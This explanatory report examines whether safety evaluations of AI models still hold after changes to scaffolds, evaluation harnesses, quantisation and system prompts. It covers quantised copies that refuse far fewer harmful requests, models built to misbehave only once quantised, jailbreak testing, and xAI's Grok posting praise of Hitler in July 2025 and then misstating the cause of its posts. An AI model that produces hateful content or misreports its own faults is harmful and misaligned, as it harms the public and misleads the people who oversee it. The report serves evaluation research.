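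1. The first call receives the whole question with its options and writes smaller questions, such as "Which applicant is likely to struggle with computers?"
2. Each worker call receives one of the smaller questions without the options. Since it has no list on which "cannot be determined" appears, it may reply with a generalisation about age.
3. The last call receives the workers' replies along with the original question and options, and chooses one.

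Gringras recorded the inputs to each call in 150 map-reduce runs. Signs of answer options, such as a letter in brackets, appeared in 75 of the 150 inputs to the first call. They appeared in none of the inputs to the first worker, 3 of the 148 inputs to the second and 5 of the 125 inputs to the third.

To see how much the options matter, he gave five of the models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open form. Without the options, the share of non-sycophantic answers rose from 33.7% to 53.3%, and the share of safe answers on BBQ rose from 94.3% to 99.2%. The share of correct answers on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 85.4% to 76.2%. Some of these gaps may come from the marking, because a program read the multiple-choice answers while another language model judged the open ones.

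A more direct test put the options back. Gringras added them to every worker's prompt for 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA, and calculated how much of the loss this recovered:

recovery = (safe with options restored − safe under map-reduce) / (safe with direct access − safe under map-reduce)

For four of the five models, a good part of the loss under map-reduce disappeared once the workers were given the answer options. Opus 4.6 gave 189 safe answers with direct access, 157 under map-reduce and 186 with the options restored, so it recovered 29 of the 32 lost safe answers, or about 91%. DeepSeek recovered 66% of its loss, Mistral 63% and GPT-5.2 40%, while Llama 4 recovered nothing. The new prompts also told the workers to consider the options, and that instruction may have helped separately from the options themselves.

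When the workers lost the answer options, the share of biased choices that DeepSeek made on BBQ questions without a determinable answer rose from 2.7% to 28.9%. Simply making the test open-ended should have raised BBQ scores, so that alone does not explain the result. Gringras leaves the cause open, but a likely explanation is that the last call still has to choose an option and bases its choice on replies from workers that were not shown that they could decline to guess.

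Much of the 7.3-point loss may therefore reflect how the scaffold handles a multiple-choice test rather than a change in how the model treats people. The February summary attributed 40–89% of the loss to the disrupted format. In the revised version, Gringras says that his comparisons cannot show how much of the loss the format caused. He also insists that the loss is real for anyone who runs these tests through this scaffold.

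How much this matters to a buyer depends on what her product does. A clinic, for example, might use a tool that sorts patients' messages into "urgent", "routine" and "not enough information". If the scaffold doesn't pass this list to its workers, the tool could make the same mistake with real patients. A chatbot that writes free replies has no such list, so the 7.3 points barely apply to it.

### Limits of the experiment

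Gringras built plain versions of the scaffolds, without the document search, memory and tuned prompts that products often have. ReAct is a weak test of agents because the model called a tool in only 3,517 of the 14,441 ReAct runs for which he had records, about 24%. In the rest, the scaffold called the model just once, much as direct access does. The equivalence found for ReAct is therefore no reassurance about an agent that browses the web or runs code.

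Scaffold names are also imprecise. LangChain, a popular toolkit for building such software, has a version of map-reduce in which the workers see the original question. On the same 50 BBQ questions, DeepSeek's score fell 4 points with LangChain's version and 28 with Gringras's. The sample is small, but an evaluation report that lists the scaffold only as "map-reduce" omits whether the workers see the question, which may account for most of the effect.

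The software also raises a conflict of interest, because Gringras used Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models under test, as the main tool for building the evaluation pipeline. Many small decisions, such as how to format a prompt or extract an answer, could have favoured it. He ran all the models through the same code and repeated the analysis without Opus 4.6. The loss under map-reduce shrank from 7.3 to 5.6 points but remained clear, and the small losses under the other two scaffolds were no longer statistically significant. But leaving out a model's scores doesn't remove its influence on the code, and he asks independent researchers to repeat the work with a pipeline built with a different model. An earlier Claude model also wrote the sycophancy questions.

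The results also depend on the marking method. In an earlier version, Gringras identified refusals by searching for keywords, which would have made four of his five exploratory findings false, reversed or exaggerated. For example, keyword matching showed that map-reduce lowered DeepSeek's refusal rate on borderline requests by 14.2 points, whereas marking by a language model showed a rise of 3.6 points.

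The experiment measured bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and needless refusal, which he calls proxy properties. He did not test whether a scaffold changes a model's ability to help with weapons or break into computers, or its tendency to deceive. The experiment gives a reason to check these in each configuration, but no estimate of the results.

### One prompt and three models

The much smaller test by Vishwarupe and colleagues separates the scaffold from the model more simply. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout each answered 15 medical, legal and technical questions under four sets of instructions. One set told the model to behave as a plain chatbot, another to ask for missing information first, a third to propose a plan and wait for approval, and the fourth to help the user verify the answer. The researchers call these scaffolds, although they were only system prompts.

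Two coders, who did not know which instructions the model had received, scored each transcript from 0 to 2 for how well it helped the user check the answer. A high score required things like a stated level of confidence, the assumptions behind the advice or a way to confirm it independently. When the coders disagreed, the lower score counted.

Twelve of the 15 questions left out information that a good answer needed. On these, Claude averaged 0.42 as a plain chatbot, but with the verification prompt all twelve of its answers received the top score of 2.00. GPT-4o averaged 0.33 under all four prompts. Llama did best as a plain chatbot, averaging 1.25, and averaged 0.50 with the verification prompt. With so few transcripts, the differences among Llama's scores could be due to chance.

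Twelve answers per prompt are also too few to show that GPT-4o cannot follow such an instruction. In an illustration in the paper, which is not part of the blinded test, GPT-4o does exactly what the verification prompt asks when a user asks whether to take potassium with a blood pressure drug. Sampling settings also differed between the models. Vishwarupe and colleagues call the work a stress test and do not claim that its results hold for other models or settings.

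Even so, Claude and GPT-4o differ too much for the verification prompt to be treated as a safety feature that is equally effective with every model. If the pharmacy in the earlier example replaced its model but kept such a prompt, its customers could lose the warnings and sources. Test results for a scaffold with one model may not hold for another model, just as results for a model in one scaffold may not hold in another.

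### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published two best scores for GPT-6 Astra on its games benchmark, ARC-AGI-3: 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number that people needed, so a model that finishes a game after a long search gets less credit than one that works out the rules quickly.

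Memory is therefore valuable. On each turn, the software shows the model the state of the game, and the model reasons in private before choosing an action. The Provider Adapter preserves this reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations (compaction), whereas the Standard harness keeps only the model's own notes. ARC Prize cannot read the reasoning that the adapter carries forward, even though it is part of the configuration being tested.

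The two headline scores also come from different reasoning effort settings, "max" in the Standard harness and "high" in the adapter. At "max", Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 98.6% in the adapter. At "high", it scored 54.8% and 99.9%. Across all six settings, the adapter added between 36 and 81 points. TNW noted that Astra at "none" in the adapter beat Astra at "max" in the Standard harness by 34 points. The best adapter run also cost less than the headline Standard run, $18,817 against $26,098. ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run for each result, so differences of a point or two between settings mean little, but the gaps between the harnesses are far larger.

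OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the benchmark with 99.9%. A footnote said the company had used its own harness, which changes two settings "to better match real-world performance" and does not specifically target the benchmark. OpenAI had argued for those settings in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol did badly. It found that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once a conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. Sol therefore had to work out the game again each turn and eventually lost the record of its early moves. OpenAI retains its models' reasoning when it trains them and when it runs them in ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex. With both settings changed, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

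The Decoder reported when the benchmark came out that ARC Prize allowed only a generic harness because it wanted to measure the intelligence of the model, not that of the people who built a system around it. In one test with a purpose-built harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game it knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. A high score in such a harness may mainly reflect the work of its designers.

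That objection has less force against the Provider Adapter, which contains no strategy for any of the games and carries forward the model's own earlier thinking. OpenAI is also right that a generic harness affects models unequally. It gives every company's model the same interface, but a model trained to rely on its stored reasoning loses more than one that was not. However, if every company supplied its own adapter, models would no longer be tested under the same conditions, and each company would have a strong incentive to make its adapter as helpful as possible.

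ARC Prize now reports the two results separately because, in its view, the harnesses measure different things. The Standard harness compares models through one minimal interface, while the adapter shows how well a model does with the memory features its provider designed. The foundation still says that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, and it does not claim that Astra is an AGI.

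### Crediting the weights or the harness

Neither score belongs to Astra's weights alone, because the same weights score differently in the other harness. An accurate report therefore has to name the harness with each score. It can assign the score to a configuration, as in "Astra in the Standard harness at 'max' scored 62.7%," or to the weights under stated conditions, as in "these weights score 62.7% when run in the Standard harness at 'max'." In the second form, both scores can be true of the same weights, just as the same lump of sugar dissolves in water but not in oil.

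The lower score, 62.7%, also reflects both Astra and its harness, as the higher one does. The Standard harness controls what the model sees and remembers, and Astra could not play at all without some such software. ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where the model could write and run code, and it built small programs to solve mazes and predict the movements of patrols. The foundation advises readers to treat those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. The same advice suits results from the other two harnesses, even though they offer less help.

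There is also no unique way to divide the credit for an improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the Standard harness, and Astra scored 99.9% in the adapter, a rise of 92.1 points. If we change the model first, the new model adds 54.9 points (from 7.8% to 62.7%) and the adapter adds 37.2. To change the harness first, we would need Sol's score in the adapter on the same games. If that score were three times its Standard score, roughly matching the increase on the public games, it would be about 23%. The adapter would then add only about 15 points and the new model about 77. The harness gets more than twice as much credit in one order as in the other because its effect depends on which model it is used with.

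Some conclusions about the weights do not need such a division. Astra far outscored Sol in the same Standard harness, so the new model is better at these games under those conditions. The 99.9% result shows that Astra's weights can produce the reasoning needed to play nearly perfectly if the surrounding software preserves it. In the terms used earlier, this is a claim about some configuration.

A company that builds a product on Astra has to find out which of the two harnesses its scaffold resembles. OpenAI advises outside developers to retain the model's reasoning and use compaction, as its own products do. A developer who leaves both off still gives her customers the same weights, but the 62.7% score is probably the better guide to how her product will perform on a long, unfamiliar task. If her scaffold does something that neither harness does, such as splitting the task among several workers,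 she has no score for it yet.

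## Quantised copies of tested models

Quantisation changes a model's weights, whereas the scaffold experiments changed only the software around them. The evaluator tested the 16-bit original of model M, but the pharmacy's product runs a 4-bit copy. The pharmacist therefore needs to know whether rounding the weights can change how the model answers a dangerous request.

### How quantisation rounds the weights

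The simplest method is to choose a step size and round every weight to the nearest multiple of it. With a step of 0.1, a weight of 0.237 becomes 0.2. The file holds only the whole number 2, and the software multiplies it by the step when it runs the model:

q = round(w / s), and the copy's weight = s × q

Here w is the original weight, s is the step and q is the whole number in the file. Four bits can distinguish 16 whole numbers, for example those from −8 to 7, so a step of 0.1 covers weights from −0.8 to 0.7. If the largest weight is 2.8, the step has to be 0.4, and a weight of 0.237 is rounded to 0.4. To keep the steps small, quantisation software usually gives each small group of weights its own step, which takes some extra space. In the main 4-bit format that Kaya (2026) studies in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, groups of 64 weights bring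 the average to 4.5 bits per weight, and groups of 32 bring it to 5.

The same rounding can change a model's output much more for one input than for another. Suppose a model multiplies two weights, 0.237 and 0.262, by two inputs and adds the products. A quantised copy rounds these weights to 0.2 and 0.3. If both inputs are 1, the original gives 0.499 and the copy gives 0.5. If the inputs are 1 and −1, the original gives −0.025 and the copy gives −0.1, which is four times as large. A real model adds up thousands of such products in each layer, so a copy may do well on ordinary text and still go wrong on other kinds.

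People who run models on their own computers mostly come across three kinds of quantised copy, known as GGUF, AWQ and GPTQ. GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary hardware. Its quantisation levels have names such as Q8_0, Q5_K_M and Q2_K, in which the number after Q gives the approximate number of bits per weight. A level can mix precisions. For example, Q4_K_M stores most blocks of weights at 4 bits and some important ones at 6, according to the *PsyLite Technical Report* (2025). AWQ and GPTQ are methods that typically produce 4-bit copies. Both run sample text through the model and use the results to choose the rounded values, so applying AWQ to the same model with different sample texts can produce different files.

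### Who makes the copies

Some developers publish quantised copies of their own models, but many come from others. The list of GGUF files in *PRISM* (2026) includes a copy of Qwen3-8B from its developer, Qwen, and copies of Llama and Mistral models from accounts named bartowski, mradermacher and QuantFactory. Making a copy takes little skill. Kaya notes that a third party can often do it with a single command, and Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, offers an online converter. Large companies also use copies that the developer did not make. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) used an 8-bit copy of Llama 3.3 70B made by the chip company AMD, because Meta had not published one.

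Users cannot always tell from a model's page whether the model is a quantised copy. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found no single label for quantised copies on Hugging Face, so it searched names and tags for terms such as "gguf" and "4bit". Companies that host models do not always state the precision either. The people who tested the original may never have seen the copy a customer uses, and whoever made the copy has often checked only that it still works.

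### Quality and refusal in 51 versions of six models

An easy check on a quantised copy is to ask it ordinary questions and see whether its answers are still good. Sahil Kadadekar, an independent researcher, examined whether a copy that passes this check can skip a separate safety test. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) covers 51 combinations of model and precision from six models in four families, including copies at different GGUF levels and copies made with AWQ and GPTQ. Six of the combinations served as baselines for the other 45.

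He measured quality with three automatic scores. BERTScore estimates how close an answer is in meaning to a reference answer, ROUGE-L compares their word sequences, and the third measures coherence. For safety, he tested whether the copies refused plainly harmful requests, resisted jailbreaks (attempts to talk them out of refusing), repeated misconceptions or gave biased answers.

Kadadekar calls a row of his table "hidden-danger" if it meets two conditions:

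change in quality ≥ −2 points, and change in refusal rate ≤ −10 points

In nine of the 45 copies, quality held up or improved while the copy refused far fewer harmful requests. A tenth narrowly missed the condition on quality. The most extreme case was Llama 3.2 1B under GPTQ, whose BERTScore rose by 8.49 points while its refusal rate fell by 68.18 points. For Phi-2 under GPTQ, BERTScore rose by 3.21 points and the refusal rate fell by 55.45. For Llama 3.2 3B under GPTQ, BERTScore did not change, but the refusal rate fell by 20.91 points. A company that tested safety only when quality had dropped would have approved all three without testing their safety.

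The format made a large difference:

| Format | Copies | Hidden-danger rows | Largest change in refusal rate according to an AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 2.60 points |
| Q6_K | 6 | 0 | 1.82 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.73 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.73 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 8.18 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 1 | 16.36 |
| AWQ | 5 | 3 | 56.82 |
| GPTQ | 6 | 4 | 51.36 |

None of the 16 copies at Q8, Q6 and Q5 was a hidden-danger row, and neither was any copy at Q4_K_M. But seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies were hidden-danger rows, even though those formats are also roughly 4-bit, like Q4_K_M. "4-bit" alone is therefore a poor description of a copy for safety purposes. Kadadekar treats Q5_K_M as the lowest level he would consider, but does not exempt it from a safety test.

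It is odd that a model's answers improved by more than 8 points after quantisation discarded most of the information in its weights. Kadadekar added the AWQ and GPTQ copies to an existing set of GGUF tests, so a difference in how the models ran could account for part of the change. The size of the losses also depends on how refusals are counted. The figure of 68.18 points for GPTQ is larger than any change the AI judge recorded for that format. By the judge's count, no Q3_K_S copy changed by as much as 10 points, so the one hidden-danger row at that level would not have qualified. The losses under AWQ and GPTQ are large by either count. A second AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 answers and agreed with the first on 89.9% of them, and all ten rows stayed in their categories.

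Kadadekar also correlated the quality measures with the safety measures within each of the six models. All 36 pairings were positive in at least one model and negative in at least one other. If quality and safety were unrelated, the sign in each model would be like a coin toss, and a given pairing would have mixed signs 31 times out of 32. The result therefore does not show that the relationship truly reverses from model to model, and he describes it only as a screen. But it does count against using quality as a stand-in for safety, which would require a consistent relationship.

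No model in the study had more than about 7 billion parameters. All the prompts were single requests in English, both judges were AI models, and one person designed and ran the work. Kadadekar limits his conclusion to the copies he tested and does not extend it to models of 13 or 70 billion parameters.

### The refusal direction

As a language model processes a request, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Earlier research found that refusal depends largely on one direction in the space of these lists. Roughly speaking, the further the activations lie along this direction, the more likely the model is to refuse. If quantisation had destroyed this direction, that would explain why quantised copies refuse less.

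The refusal direction was nearly the same in the AWQ and GPTQ copies as in the originals. Kadadekar compared the directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are identical and 0 when they are at right angles. The similarity stayed above 0.97 in every copy, an angle of at most about 14 degrees, and it was no lower in the dangerous copies than in the others.

The refusal direction can stay the same while a model's activations lie less far along it. Kaya measured how far along the direction the activations lay just before the model began its answer. In a 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B that had become more willing to continue harmful answers, this value was 0.80 lower than in the original. In another 4-bit copy it was 0.61 lower, but that copy was no more willing than the original. This measurement is not enough to tell whether a copy has become more willing either, so an evaluator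 still has to look at the answers.

Kadadekar had more success with a screen based on the wording of refusals. The dangerous copies tended to lose their stock openings and begin refusals in more varied ways. A score built from four such features flagged 22 of the 45 copies for a full safety test, including all ten whose danger was hidden or nearly hidden. He tuned the score on the same 45 copies, so it may do worse on others.

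### Why copies at the same precision behave differently

Kaya tested three chat models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, and the changes went in different directions. Llama 3.2 3B complied with 45.0% of a set of jailbreak prompts at full precision but only 34.8% in its default 4-bit copy. The copy also refused more harmless requests worded like jailbreaks, so it had not become better at judging harm. Qwen2.5-3B showed no clear change on the same prompts, but when Kaya wrote the first few words of a compliant answer for it, the share of answers it continued into harmful content rose from 18.0% to 24.2%. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test.

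Kaya then examined whether any disturbance of this size would have had the same effect. Call the original weights W and their rounding errors E, so that the 4-bit copy is W + E. He built further versions of the form

W + a × E

in which a is a number he could choose. For the weight of 0.237, whose rounding error is −0.037, the ordinary copy (a = 1) has 0.2, the version with half the error (a = ½) has 0.2185, and the mirror image (a = −1) has 0.274. He also built versions with the errors shuffled among neighbouring weights, or with random errors of the same overall size.

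In Llama 3.2 3B, compliance fell by 5.8 points with half the error and by about 10 with the full error. It rose by 3.7 points in the mirror-image version, though that change could be chance. The shuffled and random versions changed compliance by between −7.3 and +6.5 points, with an average close to zero. Kaya concludes that the change depends on the particular pattern of rounding errors, not just their size. This conclusion is tentative because there were only six shuffled and random versions, and three of them also lowered compliance, two by 6 points or more. Quality checks could miss the change in compliance, since the half-error version complied less often even though its ability to predict ordinary text had hardly changed.

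Copies of one model quantised with different software can behave differently. Kadadekar and Kaya both tested Llama 3.2 3B. Kadadekar found that it refused about 23 points less often under AWQ and 21 points less often under GPTQ. Kaya found no clear change in compliance under AWQ and a fall of 5.2 points under GPTQ, so the GPTQ copy was, if anything, more cautious. The two studies used different prompts and different copies, since Kaya made his own. Someone who looks up the safety of "Llama 3.2 3B, GPTQ" could find either result, because more than one file fits that description. In both studies, Q4_K_M had little effect on refusal rates.

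Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, also found that a quantisation method's effect on safety depends on the model. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B 1,067 difficult safety questions. At 4 bits, the QUIK method left Llama's share of safe answers almost unchanged (93.06% before and 93.25% after), while AWQ lowered it to 89.50%. Five linguists who rated Llama's answers by hand also found the QUIK copy about as safe as the original. For Mistral, AWQ did less harm than QUIK, lowering the share from 84.82% to 83.13%, while QUIK lowered it to 76.38%. A buyer therefore cannot assume that a method that is safe for one model will be safe for another.

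### Larger models and commercial formats

Companies that serve large models to many customers often use other formats. FP8 stores a number in 8 bits with values spaced more closely near zero, so that small weights keep more of their precision. NVFP4 is a 4-bit format from the chip maker NVIDIA. The AI company Reflection released its Beam model, which has 501 billion parameters, in both formats as well as at 16 bits. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the FP8 rule, which divides each group of weights by a scale:

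s = (largest weight in the group, ignoring its sign) / 448

The largest number this FP8 format can hold is 448. If the largest weight is 0.896, the scale is 0.896 / 448 = 0.002. A weight of 0.237 divided by 0.002 is 118.5, and the nearest FP8 value is 120. The copy's weight is therefore 120 × 0.002 = 0.24, which is much closer to 0.237 than the 0.2 in the earlier example.

Reflection ran its own safety tests on all three versions and found almost no difference:

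| | 16-bit | FP8 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the weights | 934 GiB | 469 GiB | about 274 GiB |
| Harmful requests refused or redirected | 88.9% | 89.7% | 88.5% |
| Harmless requests answered | 81.5% | 81.6% | 82.1% |

This is the best evidence so far that a very large model can keep its refusals through quantisation, but it does not show that size is the reason. Beam's NVFP4 copy rounds only the parts of the model called experts and leaves the rest at 16 or more bits. Reflection also chose the rounding carefully, using 1,000 long samples of the work the model is meant to do. A 4-bit copy of Beam made by someone else might behave differently. The percentages are averages over all kinds of harm, so an improvement in one area could hide a loss in another, and the company has an interest in the result.

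Most other studies of large models measure ability, not refusal. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), the FP8 copy of a 375-billion-parameter model stays within 0.7 points of the original on every benchmark, and NVFP4 lowers scores by 0.6 points on average. *Sable* (2026), a paper on proving that a computer ran a model exactly as specified, reports that 8-bit copies of Qwen2.5-32B lose at most 0.2 points on a test of general knowledge. The agent tests in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* showed no consistent loss under FP8 in models of 14 to 235 billion parameters.

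Kadadekar's argument implies that these results cannot replace a safety test. Even a score on one ability is a weak guide to scores on others. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), an NVFP4 copy of Llama 3.1 8B loses 1.3 points on general knowledge but 3.8 on school mathematics. A copy that refuses less but keeps its abilities is also less safe than one that loses both refusals and abilities, because its harmful answers are more likely to be correct.

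The direct evidence on 8-bit copies is fairly reassuring. Refusal rates changed by at most 2.60 points in Kadadekar's Q8_0 copies and by 0.8 points in Beam's FP8 copy, and none of Kaya's 8-bit copies changed significantly after he corrected for the number of tests. At 4 bits, the results range from no measurable change to the loss of most refusals.

### In what sense a copy is the same model

A quantised copy can correctly be described as the same model as the original or as a different one, depending on whether the description is about where the weights came from or what they compute. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) treats the 16-, 8- and 4-bit forms of a model as the same pretrained checkpoint in different numerical representations. *Sable* calls its own whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B "a different function" from the 16-bit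 model, and the two versions differ on the most likely next word fragment at 13.7% of positions.

By the criteria set out earlier, a quantised copy is the same trained model as its original but not the same weights file. Neither fact settles whether a safety result for the original also holds for the copy. Their shared origin gives some reason to expect similar behaviour, but Kadadekar's Llama copies refused far less often than their original. An attacker can also create a difference deliberately. As Kaya and Kadadekar both note, Egashira and colleagues showed in 2024 that it is possible to build a model that behaves well at full precision and misbehaves once quantised. Testing the original of such a model, however thoroughly, gives no assurance about the copy.

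A quantised copy does not have to be bit-for-bit identical to the tested model for the safety result to apply to it. *Assessing Safety Risks and Quantization-aware Safety Patching for Quantized Large Language Models* presents a method of repairing quantised models so that their safety matches the originals'. A repaired copy is no longer a plain rounding of the original, but the original's safety result may describe it better than it described the unrepaired copy. Identical weights are also not enough to ensure that the result applies, because a host can quantise the cache in which a running model keeps its intermediate results. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), Gemma 2 9B refused 72.8% of harmful requests with a 16-bit cache, 73.1% with a 4-bit cache and 13.4% with a 2-bit cache, all with the same weights.

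A safety result applies to a quantised copy only if the copy matches the original in the behaviour that the result is about. A copy can match on average even when many of its individual answers differ. Only 8% of the replies from Kaya's 8-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B were identical to the original's, and his AI judge's verdict changed on 9.6% of the requests. Some replies had become harmful and others harmless, so the overall rate of harmful replies moved by just 0.7 points. With a 3-bit cache, Llama 3.1 8B refused 76.6% of harmful requests, up from 65.3%, but it answered 12% of those it had previously refused. Matching on average is enough if an evaluator reported a refusal rate, but if she reported that the model would not explain how to make a certain poison, the copy has to be checked on that request.

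To check an average, Kaya recommends giving the copy and the original the same prompts and comparing every copy with the original itself. The precision of this comparison depends on how many verdicts change. If a share d of n verdicts differ but the changes cancel out, the 90% confidence interval extends on either side of zero by about

1.645 × √(d / n)

For his 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 3B, with 562 prompts and 18.5% of verdicts changed, this comes to 3.0 points. That met his 5-point standard but not the 2-point standard that Gringras used for scaffolds, which would take about 1,250 prompts. The pharmacist could run a test of that size, but a copy that passed it could still give harmful answers to nearly one more request in 50 than the original does.

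## Grok in July 2025: new instructions, same model

A company can change a product's behaviour by editing its system prompt, without changing the model's weights. On 8 July 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler in public posts. xAI later blamed old instructions that its software had added by mistake, and said this cause was independent of the underlying language model.

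### The two changes to Grok's instructions

People on the social network X, which xAI owns, can tag @grok in a post and get a public reply. In June, Musk complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media", and on 4 July he announced that xAI had improved it "significantly".

At 4:01 p.m. Pacific time on 6 July, xAI added several lines to Grok's published system prompt. The Verge reported some of them in *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’*. They included instructions to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims that are well substantiated.

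At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, an update to other software changed the instructions again by adding outdated ones to the chatbot's input. xAI described the update in a statement that Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. *Groks instructies*, a web page with a fuller copy of the statement, lists the added instructions. They told Grok to be extremely sceptical, to match the tone of the post it was answering, to reply "just like a human" and not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". None of them mentioned Jews or Hitler.

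*Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes what followed on 8 July. An account under the name Cindy Steinberg had called children killed in a flood "future fascists". Grok responded with a remark about people with such surnames in left-wing activism. When a user asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem, it named Hitler, and it also called itself "MechaHitler". According to Engadget, some of its replies contained unprompted Nazi references.

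xAI switched off Grok's replies on X at about 3:13 p.m. that day, some 16 hours after the update. It then deleted the added instructions and tested the chatbot on simulations of the threads that had set off the posts. It also rewrote the surrounding code and introduced more monitoring and more checks before release. The company apologised late on Friday, 11 July.

### The evidence for xAI's explanation

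To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system at a time to see what changes. The company blamed three of the added lines, which were about offending people, matching the tone of a post and replying like a human. It said that together they led Grok to put an engaging reply above its other values and to echo any hatred already in the thread. xAI gave no figures for these experiments, so outsiders have to take the result on trust.

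xAI also said that the update had affected no other service that used a Grok model. If so, the same weights were running elsewhere without the added instructions and without producing such posts. This supports the company's explanation, but the instructions were not the only difference. Other services did not have to answer public threads in which some users were trying to provoke the chatbot.

The lines that xAI added on 6 July are another possible cause. Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, initially suspected them, and after the posts xAI removed the permission to be politically incorrect from Grok 3's prompt. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* notes that the prompt of the next model, Grok 4, still contains a similar permission. Daily Dot reported that users had found strange replies from as early as 5 July, before either change. The 7 July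 update cannot explain those replies, though they may have been odd in some other way.

While the incident was ongoing, Grok's account gave a different explanation, calling its posts "an unacceptable error from an earlier model iteration". If xAI's explanation is correct, this was wrong, because the change was to the instructions, not the model. The next day, Musk replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 in a release planned before the incident. A user who followed only Grok's account could easily have concluded that xAI had fixed the problem by replacing a bad model.

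Grok 4 had a related fault. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web, found jokes about the incident and sometimes answered "MechaHitler". In response, xAI changed the prompt again to tell the model not to rely on outside sources about its own identity.

### What an evaluation could have told users

xAI wrote that the update was "independent of the underlying language model that powers @grok." This could mean that the update left the weights unchanged, or that any model would have produced such posts under the same instructions. xAI's ablations support the first reading but provide no evidence about the second, because the company reported no tests of the instructions on other models.

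xAI said that it tests each new model in two stages. It first evaluates the language model alone for "raw intelligence and general hygiene". It then connects the model to the @grok software and tests the whole system, including the system prompt and tools, with the kinds of users found on X.

Suppose xAI had carried out both stages well and Grok 3 had passed. On 8 July the first result would still have been accurate, since the weights were the same, but users could have learned nothing from it about the posts they were seeing. The second result would not have helped either, because it applied to @grok with its earlier instructions, which @grok had stopped using at 11 p.m. the night before. Evaluators who test whole systems instead of models therefore still need a rule for which later changes require a new test.

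Whether a result is true also depends on how broadly it is worded. "Grok 3 did not praise Hitler under the prompt we tested" would have remained true, but "Grok 3 does not praise Hitler under any prompt" would have been false all along, even before the account began posting such praise.

### Whether the weights share the blame

Some critics thought that xAI placed too little of the blame on the model itself. Ian Bicking argued, in a comment that Willison called astute, that a change to the system prompt cannot push other companies' models into racism and Nazism. Willison added that if a few lines were enough to do this to Grok, xAI had been less careful about the model's safety than other providers.

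The added instructions were mild, which supports this argument. A person told to be blunt and match the tone of a conversation would not normally take that as permission to praise Hitler, and users can reasonably expect the same of a safe model. However, Bicking did not test his comparison with other models. A researcher could do so by giving several models the same instructions and the same threads from X. If only Grok 3 produced such posts, the difference would lie in its weights.

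In xAI's defence, developers train models to follow system prompts because customers want to set the tone and role of their products. A novelist, for example, may want a model to write dialogue for a fascist character. That is a reason for a model to accept unusual instructions when writing fiction, but Grok was posting as itself to the general public.

xAI and Bicking can both be right because they are making different comparisons. xAI removed instructions while keeping the weights fixed, and found that the instructions made the difference. Bicking imagines changing the weights under the same instructions, and expects the weights to make the difference. GPT-6 Astra's best score likewise depended on both the model and the harness. The posts show that at least one configuration of Grok 3 praises Hitler, and that behavior depends on its weights as well as its prompt. Deleting the instructions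 fixed the account but left the weights unchanged, so another company that wrote similar instructions for a product built on Grok 3 might have had the same trouble. An evaluator could have warned users of this risk by testing the model under careless or hostile system prompts.

### Experiments that vary only the prompt

In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models the same requests under different system prompts. Their eight kinds of prompt included one that prioritized answering, one that prioritized refusing and one that prioritized asking for clarification. They wrote each kind at three levels of clarity. A vague prompt only named the priority, an explicit one stated when the priority applied, and the most detailed one also included instructions for when the model was unsure. They worded each of the 24 combinations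 in three different ways.

To analyze refusals, the researchers sent 850 requests, some harmful and some harmless, to ten models with public weights. To save money, they sent only 28 to 30 requests to GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

A model that refuses more harmful requests may have become better at recognising harm, or it may simply refuse more of everything. Gupta and Tanwisuth separated these possibilities with two measures from signal detection theory, a method that psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty:

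d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and F is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A higher d′ means the model's refusals separate harmful requests from harmless ones better, and a lower c means the model refuses more readily.

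For example, a model that refuses 84% of harmful requests and 16% of harmless ones has a d′ of 2 and a c of 0. If a stricter prompt raises these rates to 93% and 31%, c falls to −0.5 but d′ is still 2. A test that used only harmful requests would nevertheless show an improvement of nine percentage points.

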